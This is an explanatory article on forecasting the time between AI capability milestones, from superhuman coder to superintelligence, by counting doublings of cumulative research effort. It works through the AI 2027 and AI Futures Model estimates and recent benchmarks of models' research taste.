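# Forecasting the time between AI milestones from doublings of cumulative research effort

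## What it means to measure the gap between AI milestones in research effort

An effort-based forecast of AI progress estimates how long AI will take to reach a higher level of ability from the amount of research needed to get there. The forecaster estimates that amount, usually in doublings of all the research done in the field so far, and then estimates how quickly people and AI systems working together could do that much research. Most such forecasts concern AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing part of the work of AI research to far surpassing the people who now do it.

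Extending a trend line to predict a date is simpler, but it works only while the workforce behind the trend keeps growing as it has in the past, and in AI research this no longer holds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that AI systems' share of approved code at the AI company Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If the labour behind AI progress is about to multiply, a forecaster needs to know how progress depends on labour, which a trend plotted against time doesn't show.

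### Computing power and software

AI systems get better partly because developers use more computing power ("compute"), either by spending more on chips or by buying better ones. The rest of the improvement comes from software, which in this literature means nearly everything except the hardware: the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, the data, and the "scaffolding" that lets a language model use tools or work in a chain with other models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives examples of both. OpenAI's GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 with much more compute, yet it could write working programs, while GPT-2 mostly produced rambling text. Software improvements cut the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

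"Effective compute" is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, which lets forecasters place both kinds of improvement on a single scale. If 2025 software achieves ten times as much per operation as 2020 software, a 2025 training run has ten times the effective compute of a 2020 run with the same physical compute.

Forecasters who count research effort usually hold physical compute fixed and ask how far software research could go alone. The usual reason, given by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) in *Takeoff Forecast*, is that developers can use a better algorithm in the next AI system almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to produce at scale. Chan and colleagues estimate that the hardware delay is years, because hardware has to be built as well as designed. If takeoff lasts only a year or two, new chips would arrive too late to matter much. Fixed compute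 still limits software research, because researchers need chips to run their experiments.

AI companies will keep buying chips during a takeoff, as Forethought acknowledges, so the assumption leaves out one source of progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, dropped this assumption in December 2025, when its *AI Futures Model*, which includes growth in compute, replaced its earlier forecasts.

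### Research stock and effort doublings

Research effort is the input to software research. The simplest unit is one person working for a year, though some models also adjust for skill and for the compute available for experiments. The research stock is all the effort spent up to a given date. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain that the running total matters more than the current headcount because technology builds on all earlier work. A laboratory that doubles its staff starts adding to the total twice as fast, but its software does not immediately become twice as good.

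The stock is conveniently stated in years of work at a fixed level of staffing, such as the "2025-research-years" that Kokotajlo and Lifland use. An effort doubling is a doubling of this stock, so going from stock *A* to stock *B* takes log₂(*B*/*A*) doublings.

Forecasters count doublings of research effort rather than years because ideas get harder to find. Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they tend to discover the easy ones first. Economists call this the "fishing-out" effect, and according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it appears in virtually every field studied. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data scraped off the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training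 data.

Fishing out implies only that later steps take more research effort than earlier ones. Counting in doublings requires the stronger assumption that a given proportional improvement in software always takes the same proportional increase in the research stock. Software quality is then proportional to *S*^*r*, where *S* is the research stock and *r* is a constant. Doubling the stock multiplies software quality by 2^*r*, whether the field began with ten years of work or a thousand.

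If a field has 10 years of work behind it, doubling its cumulative effort takes 10 more years of work, which brings the total to 20. The next doubling takes another 20.

| Effort doubling | Stock before | Stock after | Time for the original workforce | Time for a workforce 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20 | 10 years | 1 year |
| Second | 20 | 40 | 20 years | 2 years |
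| Third | 40 | 80 | 40 years | 4 years |

Suppose the original workforce completes the first doubling in 10 years, and a workforce ten times as productive then takes over. The second doubling will take two years and the third four, because each doubling requires twice as much work as the one before. A forecaster who measured the gap in years would divide the first doubling's 10 years by ten and wrongly predict one year for the second. Smaller gaps also grow with the stock of past research. Half a doubling takes about 4 years of the original workforce's work when the stock is 10 such years, and nearly 17 when the stock is 40.

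AI software has nonetheless improved at a fairly steady pace because the workforce has been growing. In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, for example, Tom Davidson expected cumulative spending on software research to grow by about 25% a year once investors recognised the value of advanced AI, and estimated that each doubling of that total yields about 1.25 doublings of software. Software would then grow by about 31% a year and double every 2.2 years. If annual spending levelled off, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

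The AI Futures Project found in 2025 that its earlier model for dating the first superhuman coder had not properly allowed for diminishing returns. That model implied that if AI made research permanently twice as fast, software would grow twice as fast forever. When progress depends on cumulative effort, the speedup fades. If cumulative effort is growing by 25% a year and AI permanently doubles the flow of new effort, growth jumps to 50% and then falls back towards 25% as the total catches up with the larger flow. The field ends up one effort doubling ahead of where it would have been, a lead of a little under three years. Correcting this mistake and lowering the estimated help from early AI systems made the AI Futures Project's median date for the milestone about two years later.

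### Human-only time and the progress multiplier

Human-only time is how long a step would take if AI gave no help. Kokotajlo and Lifland set it up as a thought experiment in which an AI that can do all the coding in AI research already exists, but people have to build the next milestone without using it to speed up their work. The number of researchers and the supply of hardware stay fixed, and nobody may train a system with more total compute than the existing one took. If the starting stock of research effort is *S* years of work and the gap is *d* effort doublings, the human-only time is *S* × (2^*d* − 1) years. A human-only time of 20 years means the gap contains 20 years of work for the present staff, though no one expects them to do it unaided.

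The progress multiplier helps convert this distance into a date. It is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it, again with compute roughly fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a company estimate it by asking how many weeks of progress without AI help would equal one week with it. If the answer is five weeks, the multiplier is 5. In later work, the same group calls the multiplier "uplift".

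The multiplier applies to the pace of research as a whole. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person speeds up research by much less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and then decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland include delays from scarce compute in the multiplier. They leave out the slowdown that occurs as easy ideas run out, because the number of doublings already accounts for it and it would otherwise be counted twice.

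### Where the approach comes from

The mathematics comes from growth economics. In the early 1990s, many models implied that a larger research effort would make an economy grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. In Jones's alternative, long-run growth depends on factors such as the population growth rate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that because ideas get harder to find, a fixed number of researchers cannot keep technology growing exponentially, but a growing number can. Jones's equation also allows for a "stepping-on-toes" effect, which the toy case above ignores. Twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

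Once AI can do research, improving its software is equivalent to adding researchers, so technological progress expands the research workforce. Ord traces this idea to computer scientists such as Ray Solomonoff, who modeled it mathematically in 1985. In economics, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) lists the replacement of human researchers by AI as a longer-term prospect that could raise growth.

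Davidson's 2023 report turned these ideas into a forecasting procedure by treating takeoff time as a distance divided by a speed. The distance was the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that can perform all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. In a simple version with no help from AI, effective compute grew roughly tenfold every two years, so covering that distance took about eight years. Including AI's help along the way and allowing for uncertainty in the inputs lowered the median to about three years.

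Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast, a supplement to *AI 2027*, kept Davidson's assumption about doublings and applied it to specific kinds of AI:

- **Superhuman coder (SC):** does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** does the whole job as well as the best human researcher, including the choice of experiments, again faster and in many copies.
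- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR):** has a lead over the best human researcher twice as large as the best researcher's lead over the median one.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** is far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

Davidson's framework could not directly forecast milestones of this sort. But naming them also reveals a weakness in measuring research effort as a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and considers that implausible. The objection matters most for the later milestones, where the gap is mainly in skill.

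### The four quantities in every forecast

A forecaster using this method has to estimate the distance between the milestones, the research stock at the start, the returns to research effort and the speed-up from AI. Suppose the distance is *D* doublings of software quality, and each effort doubling yields *r* of them. The gap is then *D*/*r* effort doublings, and with a stock *S* and a constant multiplier *m* the calendar time comes to

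*S* × (2^(*D*/*r*) − 1) / *m*.

With a distance of 3 doublings, returns of 1.5, a stock of 10 years and a multiplier of 10, the gap is two effort doublings, or 30 years of human-only time and 3 calendar years. Halving the stock or doubling the multiplier would cut the calendar time to 1.5 years. The returns have a larger effect because they are in the exponent. At *r* = 1 the same step takes 7 years, and at *r* = 3 it takes 1 year. This example keeps the multiplier fixed, but actual forecasts let it rise during the step as the AI improves.

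The returns also determine whether progress speeds up once AI does all the research. Each effort doubling requires twice as much work as the last. If *r* is above 1, the automated workforce more than doubles during each effort doubling, so the next one takes less time. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million but only 40 to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion, because more people also came up with more ideas for producing food. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fades. Experts disagree about whether *r* is above or below 1 for AI software, and Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), attribute the disagreement to flawed data and models.

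## Setting the milestones and the distance between them

The term "superhuman" places an AI above the human level but doesn't specify how far above. To count the doublings between milestones, a forecaster needs each milestone to have a definite position on a scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined most of their milestones by comparing AIs with the staff of OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the AI race in *AI 2027*.

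### The AI 2027 definitions

A company has a superhuman coder (SC) when 5% of its computing budget could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Coding includes implementing experiments but not thinking them up or deciding which to run. Speed means how fast an agent finishes tasks, excluding time spent waiting for experiments, rather than how fast the model produces text. The agents must also be able to match other top coders who have different specialities.

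Under the 5% limit, an AI that could do the job only by using most of the company's chips would not qualify. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that OpenBrain would own the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027, and that 5% of them could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher. They treat these copies as equal to 50,000 agents, about 30 times OpenBrain's projected research staff, working at 30 times the speed of the best humans. The staff projection assumes no automation of research, because otherwise a company could reach the milestone just by laying people off.

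The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to meet the same conditions for the whole research job, measured against the company's best researcher. Coding is part of that job, so SC cannot arrive after SAR, though the two would arrive together if coding were the last missing skill. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) keeps the 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers but is more skilled, with a lead over SAR twice as large as SAR's lead over an automated version of the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) extends this to every cognitive task. In each field, its lead over the best professional is twice that professional's lead over the field's median, which is lower than the median at a leading AI company.

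Speed and numbers are the same for SAR and SIAR, so the whole distance between them is a difference in skill.

### The gap between the median and the best researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure skill by the value of a researcher's work, and they use the gap between the median researcher and the best as their unit of distance. They assume that the value of researchers' work follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation then multiplies the value by the same factor, so equal ratios are equal distances, and going from 1 to 3 is the same distance as going from 3 to 9.

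Suppose the best researcher's work is worth *k* times the median researcher's. SAR is one gap above the median, at *k*, and SIAR is two gaps higher, at *k* × *k*² = *k*³. If *k* is 3.25, SIAR is about 10.6 times as skilled as the best human. On a linear scale, the best researcher would lead the median by 2.25, so SIAR would be 4.5 above the best researcher, at 7.75, and only about 2.4 times as skilled. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the logarithmic scale because they think it fits researchers' abilities better.

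The step from SAR to SIAR is two gaps by definition, so it takes twice as many effort doublings as the step from the automated median researcher to SAR, provided each effort doubling multiplies the value of AI labour by the same factor. This ratio holds whatever the size of *k*, but *k* greatly affects how much faster research would go once SIAR exists, because an error in *k* is squared in that estimate.

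The estimate of *k* comes from a small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, and for research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, it was 3.25 times. Beyond SAR, they use the figure for taste, because code would be plentiful by then and choosing experiments would probably limit research more.

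Answers from eight friends of the forecasters are a thin basis for a unit of measurement. If the figure were 6.25 instead of 3.25, SIAR would be 39 times as skilled as the best researcher. Another problem is that the question was about the pace of research, which depends on computing power as well as people, while the definition of SIAR excludes compute bottlenecks. If a shortage of chips limits what a brilliant staff can do, the answers understate how much more valuable its labour is. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that measuring labour directly would give similar results, and they cite the large differences in pay at AI companies as further evidence of a wide gap.

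Pay fits the lognormal curve less well in the lower half. It suggests that the median researcher is much closer to the worst than to the best, presumably because companies turn weak applicants away. SIAR depends only on the upper half of the distribution, but the estimate for ASI uses the lower half too. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median machine learning professional is slightly better than the worst researcher at a leading company, so they estimate that moving to a field-wide comparison takes a little less than one more step the size of SAR to SIAR. They add about half a step for extending the skill to every other cognitive task, because they expect much of it to transfer. The total from SIAR to ASI is 1.25 steps. Their simulation uses a median of 1.5, with an 80% range from 0.3 to 7.5, which is so wide that the position of ASI is close to a guess.

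### The milestones in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 still uses the gap between the median and the best researcher, but defines the best as the 99.9th percentile. Its developers set the median researcher's taste at 1 and assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.70, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53.

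| Position | Standard deviations above the median | Taste if the gap is 3.25 | Taste if the gap is 3.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best researcher and SAR | 3.1 | 3.25 | 3.70 |
| SIAR | 9.3 | 34 | 51 |

The model relies less on speed and numbers. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff using 5% of the project's compute. It need not be 30 times faster. A SAR is an AI that would give a present-day company as much taste as it would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its top one.

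The developers also added Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, a milestone between SIAR and ASI in generality. A TED-AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. If it were brought into the present day and given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any 10% of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. ASI has to do the same jobs, beating the best human by twice as much as the best human beats the median professional. "Median professional" here means the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for that profession. Without a convention like this, the bar would depend on how many people work in a field and how good they are.

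The model translates AI research skill into general ability by having the user enter how many median-to-best gaps above SAR an AI must be to count as a TED-AI. The developers describe this translation as very rough. A forecast date for TED-AI or ASI therefore combines a calculation about AI research with a guess about how well research skill carries over to the rest of the economy.

### Effective compute as an alternative scale

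Davidson's 2023 report measured distance in effective compute. This measure doesn't require surveying researchers, and it has no natural stopping point at the human level. The AI Futures Model also uses effective compute as its underlying measure of capability.

The disadvantage of using effective compute as the scale is that a 10,000-fold increase means little until someone works out what the resulting AI can do. The conversion to research skill is uncertain, so using effective compute shifts the uncertainty to that conversion without removing it. One person who models takeoffs had assumed that ten times the effective compute speeds up research fourfold by making the researchers better. The same modeller got a speedup of only 2.2 times by combining the AI 2027 survey with a separate estimate of the compute between a weaker and a stronger human expert. A tenfold gain in skill, roughly the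 step from SAR to SIAR, would take about 46 times more effective compute at the first rate and more than 800 times at the second.

### Skill beyond the human range

A SIAR would be 9.3 standard deviations above the median researcher. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²⁰ is that far above the median, so nobody has observed how much difference skill at that level makes. The calculation assumes that each further standard deviation still multiplies taste by the same factor.

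Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI's choice of experiments alone could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best human's, mainly because they see no levelling off near the top of the human range. They estimate that the median researcher at a frontier company is at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, as good at choosing experiments as the median AI researcher worldwide, and that the company's best researcher is about 3 times as good as its median one.

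Kokotajlo and Lifland then reason by analogy with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The best possible human might be about as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their ordinary peers. They suppose that among the people of a thousand Earths, or a million, someone would have perhaps 10 times the taste of the best person alive, roughly the level of SIAR. Nonhuman minds could go further, since their designers can change the brain's size and how it learns. They call this highly speculative.

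The many-Earths argument fits poorly with a lognormal curve. The best of 1,000 researchers is typically about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million about 4.8. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53, so having a thousand times as many researchers only doubles the taste of the best one, and having a million times as many raises it 3.4-fold. To get a factor of 10 from a larger population, taste would need a heavier tail than the model assumes. The case for SIAR then depends mostly on minds unlike ours, about which a survey of human researchers provides little information.

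Readers of the AI Futures Model raised related doubts when it came out. One was unsure whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times better. The developers answered that the model caps taste, so taste grows more slowly than exponentially in practice, and that they consider the exponential a good approximation only around the human range. The same reader suspected that the model undervalues the very best people, because it averages taste across the staff while a few top researchers set the direction for everyone. The developers agreed that a different way of combining individuals' taste might be better, but had not had time to build it.

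Another reader questioned whether taste is a general ability. On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative. People learn these rules by running experiments, and the rules go out of date as the field changes. An AI with excellent taste in today's methods would have to keep relearning it, at a rate limited by how many experiments it could run. If that is right, a SIAR would have to maintain its lead, and scarce compute would slow the growth of its taste as well as the research itself.

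The model may also be too cautious. The first AI to surpass every human might easily find many ideas that no earlier researcher could have reached, because nobody else had been competing for them. Each step above the human range would then be worth more than the steps within it. Comparing the very best researchers with those just below them gives a partial check. The model's developers surveyed 12 people and calculated the rise in taste per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top, divided by the rise per standard deviation between the median and the top. A lognormal distribution implies a ratio of 1. The median answer implied 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100. These results mildly support equal steps up to the best human but don't test the steps above, and the developers treat the sample with great caution.

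### Measuring the research taste of AI systems

Placing an actual AI on this scale requires testing its taste. *TastyBench* (2025) uses "tactical taste" for designing experiments and interpreting their results, as distinct from choosing what to work on. Most early tests were retrospective. For example, they had models rank finished papers. In 2026, researchers began testing models' judgment about experiments before anyone knew the results.

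Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the tactical part in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model, and separated taste from coding by dividing the work between two AIs. The model under test proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent (Anthropic's Opus 4.8) implemented them, and the model under test drew conclusions from the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the problems under the same rules with the same coding agent. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline.

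The score is a compute multiplier. A model scores 2 if it uses 20 hours of chip time to match a result that took the expert 40. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 scored 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, and Opus 5.5's final scores were only 1.14 times the experts'. A model can save a lot of compute but improve the final result only slightly if improvements get harder to find as a run goes on.

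A compute multiplier is close to the unit that Kokotajlo and Lifland had in mind, but nobody knows where the hired experts fall in a frontier company's range of skill. If they were equal to its median researcher, and the gap between the median and the best researcher were a factor of 3.25, a multiplier of 2.30 would put Opus 5.5 about 70% of the way from the median to the best on a logarithmic scale, with a confidence interval of 12% to 125%. If the experts were already as good as the company's best researcher, Opus 5.5 would be past SAR on this kind of work.

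This kind of work suits AI because the problems come ready-made and the model gets a quick, reliable score showing whether it is improving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the problems, the multiplier for the slightly older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop is not statistically significant. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so this result does little to distinguish the models from the experts.

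Jaffe and Sherburn then put the recent trend into the AI Futures Model, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. That calculation assumes that the parts of taste they did not test, such as choosing a problem, improve as fast as the parts they did.

Models have done much worse at choosing between research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score AI-written proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then revise their scores. The researchers still often disagreed, so Baig and colleagues kept only judgments made with strong confidence and pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched that choice 60% of the time,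 and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The answers counted as correct are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered view. The gap between 60% and 77% could therefore partly reflect quick impressions that the human researchers happened to share.

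Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, had every idea tried instead of relying on opinions about untried ones. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments in batches of five, sometimes alone and sometimes as a team. They predicted whether each experiment would pass a preset threshold, then ranked the five by how much each was worth pursuing. Other AI agents attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

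The auditors and novelty judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. Separate AI reviewers judged that 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models were worse at picking out their own best ideas. Their first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. Their predictions beat a base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the proposals, predicted about as well.

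SAR has to match the best human at the whole research job, including choosing the problem and working on it efficiently. By TasteVal alone, the leading models of late 2026 could be most of the way to that level in taste, but the results on choosing between ideas put them well short of it. A forecasting model that uses a single number for taste has to average over this difference. The part of taste that is improving fastest is also the easiest to measure.

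## Estimating the doublings in a gap: the AI 2027 calculation

The *AI 2027* forecast has three steps: from the superhuman coder (SC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), from SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Each step needs an estimate of its human-only time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the first by considering what an SC might lack. They used a formula for the other two, so readers can recompute those estimates.

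### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

How long a company would need to get from SC to SAR without AI help or extra chips depends on why the SC isn't already an SAR.

| What separates the first SC from an SAR | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| Missing training that costs no more compute than the SC's did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
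| Missing training that costs much more compute | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |
| An unsolved scientific problem | 30% | about 5 years (2 to 15) |

The 15% reflects how badly people predict which skills will be hard to automate. An AI that learned to code might learn the rest of a researcher's job in the process. It's also possible that great scientists differ from great engineers mainly in what they know, and that both plan and notice when they are stuck in much the same way.

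In the second and third cases, the SC's training didn't teach it to do research, so the company has to build new practice tasks. An AI might manage a team of SCs trying to replicate a paper, or predict an experiment's result before it runs. An AI whose training data stop six months ago could try to identify the breakthroughs made since then. This kind of work is difficult to score, but a company with an SC has presumably dealt with scoring whether a program does what the scientist in charge intended, which is also difficult.

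If the new tasks take little compute to run, most of the time goes into designing and testing them. They would need far more compute if they involved large teams of agents working on projects that would take people years. The company can't buy more chips in this thought experiment, so it would then have to wait for better algorithms to reduce the compute needed.

In the last case, current methods can't produce a researcher at all. Research might require learning from very few examples, which the SC's design might not allow. Or research might be hard to grade, since tests can show that code works but not that a paper has advanced its field. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a problem like this to take years but not decades. They point to game-playing AI, where by their count it took about a decade to get from AlphaGo to the much more data-efficient EfficientZero. They also assume that the SC arrives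 in March 2027, and think most obstacles big enough to block an SAR then would have blocked the SC too.

The comparison with game-playing AI probably understates the human-only time, because AI research gained staff and chips throughout that decade. The same progress would have taken longer if both had stayed fixed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the four cases as a 15% chance of no gap and otherwise a median gap of 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. Combining the three nonzero cases directly also gives a median of about 4 years, but the upper end of the interval is nearer 12 years than 10. Including the 15% chance of no gap lowers the overall median to about 3.4 years. This step does not calculate how research gets harder as cumulative research effort grows, though the forecasters tried to allow for that in their guesses about the years.

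### Turning the first gap into doublings

The later steps need a starting point whose skill relative to human researchers is known. The SC is a poor choice because its definition covers only coding, so Kokotajlo and Lifland start from the automated median researcher in their definition of SIAR.

AI 2027 expects this AI to appear up to three months before the SC. It guesses that the SC's research taste will match the company's 25th percentile, but that its coding will more than make up for this. It converts the three months into up to three human-only years, on the grounds that an SC makes research five times faster. Three months at five times the normal pace is 15 months of work, so three years looks too high.

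Adding this interval to the 4 years from SC to SAR gives a median of 5 years from the automated median researcher to SAR, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The gap can't be zero even if the first SC is already an SAR, because an SAR is by definition much better than the median researcher.

The upper end of 25 years is hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the 90th percentile for SC to SAR as 20 years when explaining the upper end, but as 10 years in their summary of the same step. Adding 3 years to the 10 would make the upper end 13 years. The next calculation magnifies the difference.

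The last input is the research stock when the automated median researcher arrives. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at about 10 years of work at 2025 staffing, which they call a quick estimate. This stock includes the work done before 2025 and the work done from then until roughly when the SC arrives.

With these two numbers, the calculation from SAR to SIAR is short:

1. The stock is 10 years at the automated median researcher and 10 + 5 = 15 years at SAR.
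2. Going from 10 to 15 takes log₂(15/10) = 0.585 effort doublings.
3. SIAR's lead over SAR is twice SAR's lead over the median researcher, so the next step takes 2 × 0.585 = 1.17 effort doublings.
4. That multiplies the stock by 2^1.17, which is the same as 1.5², or 2.25. The stock at SIAR is 15 × 2.25 = 33.75 years.
5. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves 18.75, which the forecast rounds to 19.

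For a stock *S* and a first gap of *g* years, the human-only time from SAR to SIAR is

(*S* + *g*) × ((*S* + *g*)/*S*)² − (*S* + *g*).

Step 3 holds only if the returns to research effort stay constant.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also considered a first gap of 10 years. In that case, the stock doubles from 10 to 20 before SAR and has to double twice more, to 80, to reach SIAR, which takes 60 years. The table also includes the two ends of their interval, and its last column extends the calculation to ASI.

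| Median researcher to SAR | Effort doublings in that gap | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.14 | 2.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 5 years | 0.58 | 19 years | 80 years |
| 10 years | 1 | 60 years | 560 years |
| 25 years | 1.81 | 394 years | about 18,000 years |

The published interval for SAR to SIAR is 2.3 to 380 years, close to the 2.3 and 394 in the table. This match is expected because the simulation holds the stock at 10 in every run and a longer first gap always gives a longer second one, so the 10th and 90th percentiles of the first gap produce the 10th and 90th percentiles of the second. If the upper end of the first gap had been 13 years, the upper end of the second would have been about 99 years.

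Twice as many doublings can take far more than twice as long. If the first gap is 1 year, it adds little to the stock, and the second gap is 2.3 times as long. If the first gap is 25 years, the second is almost 16 times as long, because its doublings start from a larger stock and there are more of them.

### Extending the calculation to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the last step in "jumps", where one jump is the number of effort doublings between SAR and SIAR. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, called their argument impossible to interpret, and one of the forecasters restated it in the discussion underneath. Of the 1.25 jumps in the original estimate, 0.75 came from comparing the AI with the whole field instead of one company, and 0.5 from extending its lead to other cognitive tasks. The forecaster raised the total to 1.5 because returns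 to research effort would probably fall along the way.

With the median inputs, one jump multiplies the stock by 2.25, so 1.5 jumps multiply it by 2.25^1.5, or 3.375. The stock grows from 33.75 years to about 114, an increase of about 80 years of work.

The published median is 95 years because the simulation varies both the first gap and the number of jumps. A run with a long first gap starts the last step with a larger stock and also has more doublings to complete. The long runs therefore lengthen by more than the short runs shorten, which raises the median.

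The same effect explains the published upper end of a million years. If the first gap is 20 years and the last step requires four jumps, both within the forecasters' 80% intervals, the stock at SIAR is 270 years and the last step takes about 1.8 million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think their 90th percentile is probably too high, but they think software progress could conceivably slow dramatically before ASI if nobody added computing power.

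The critique pointed out that the medians for the three steps add up to well over a century of human work, though medians do not strictly add. With the median inputs, the world would have to do more than ten times as much research after the automated median researcher as before it.

Every step after the first depends on a single ratio, *q*, which is the stock at SAR divided by the stock at the automated median researcher. The stock is 10 × *q* at SAR, 10 × *q*³ at SIAR and 10 × *q*⁶ at ASI. A forecaster who judged the first gap to be 6 years instead of 5 would get 25 years instead of 19 for the next step, and 127 instead of 80 for the last. Forecasters probably can't tell 5 years from 6 in a thought experiment of this kind.

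### The returns to research effort implied by the forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated their human-only times without choosing a value for *r*, the returns to research effort. They calculated *r* afterwards as the number of doublings of the progress multiplier per doubling of research effort. Based on their survey of researchers, they estimated that research gets about five times faster between the automated median researcher and SAR. A fivefold increase is 2.32 doublings, and the gap takes 0.585 effort doublings, so *r* is 2.32/0.585, or about 4. If the gap instead takes 10 years, it takes exactly one effort doubling, and *r* is about 2.3.

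A value of 4 is at the high end of Davidson's estimates, and 2.3 is close to Davidson's best guess of 2 in 2022. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that they give more weight to new abilities than Davidson did. Davidson relied mainly on how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older result, then doubled the estimate to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is too little, because older algorithms may be unable to reach some abilities with any amount of compute. They compare this to the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best computer engines.

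In December 2025, when the AI Futures Project compared this forecast with its new model, it gave *r* as 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. These values match the later steps:

- **SAR to SIAR:** the multiplier rises tenfold, from 25 to 250, over about 1.2 effort doublings. Ten is 3.32 doublings, and 3.32/1.2 = 2.77.
- **SIAR to ASI:** the multiplier rises eightfold, from 250 to 2,000. With the published medians, the stock grows from about 34 years to 129, which is 1.92 effort doublings. Eight is 3 doublings, and 3/1.92 = 1.56.

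The drop from 4 to 2.77 comes mostly from Kokotajlo and Lifland measuring the two gaps differently, rather than from falling returns. For the first gap they used a fivefold gain that includes engineering skill, and for the next they used the survey's 3.25-fold gain in research taste. If they had used 3.25 for both, *r* would have been about 2.9 each time, as the rule of twice the doublings requires.

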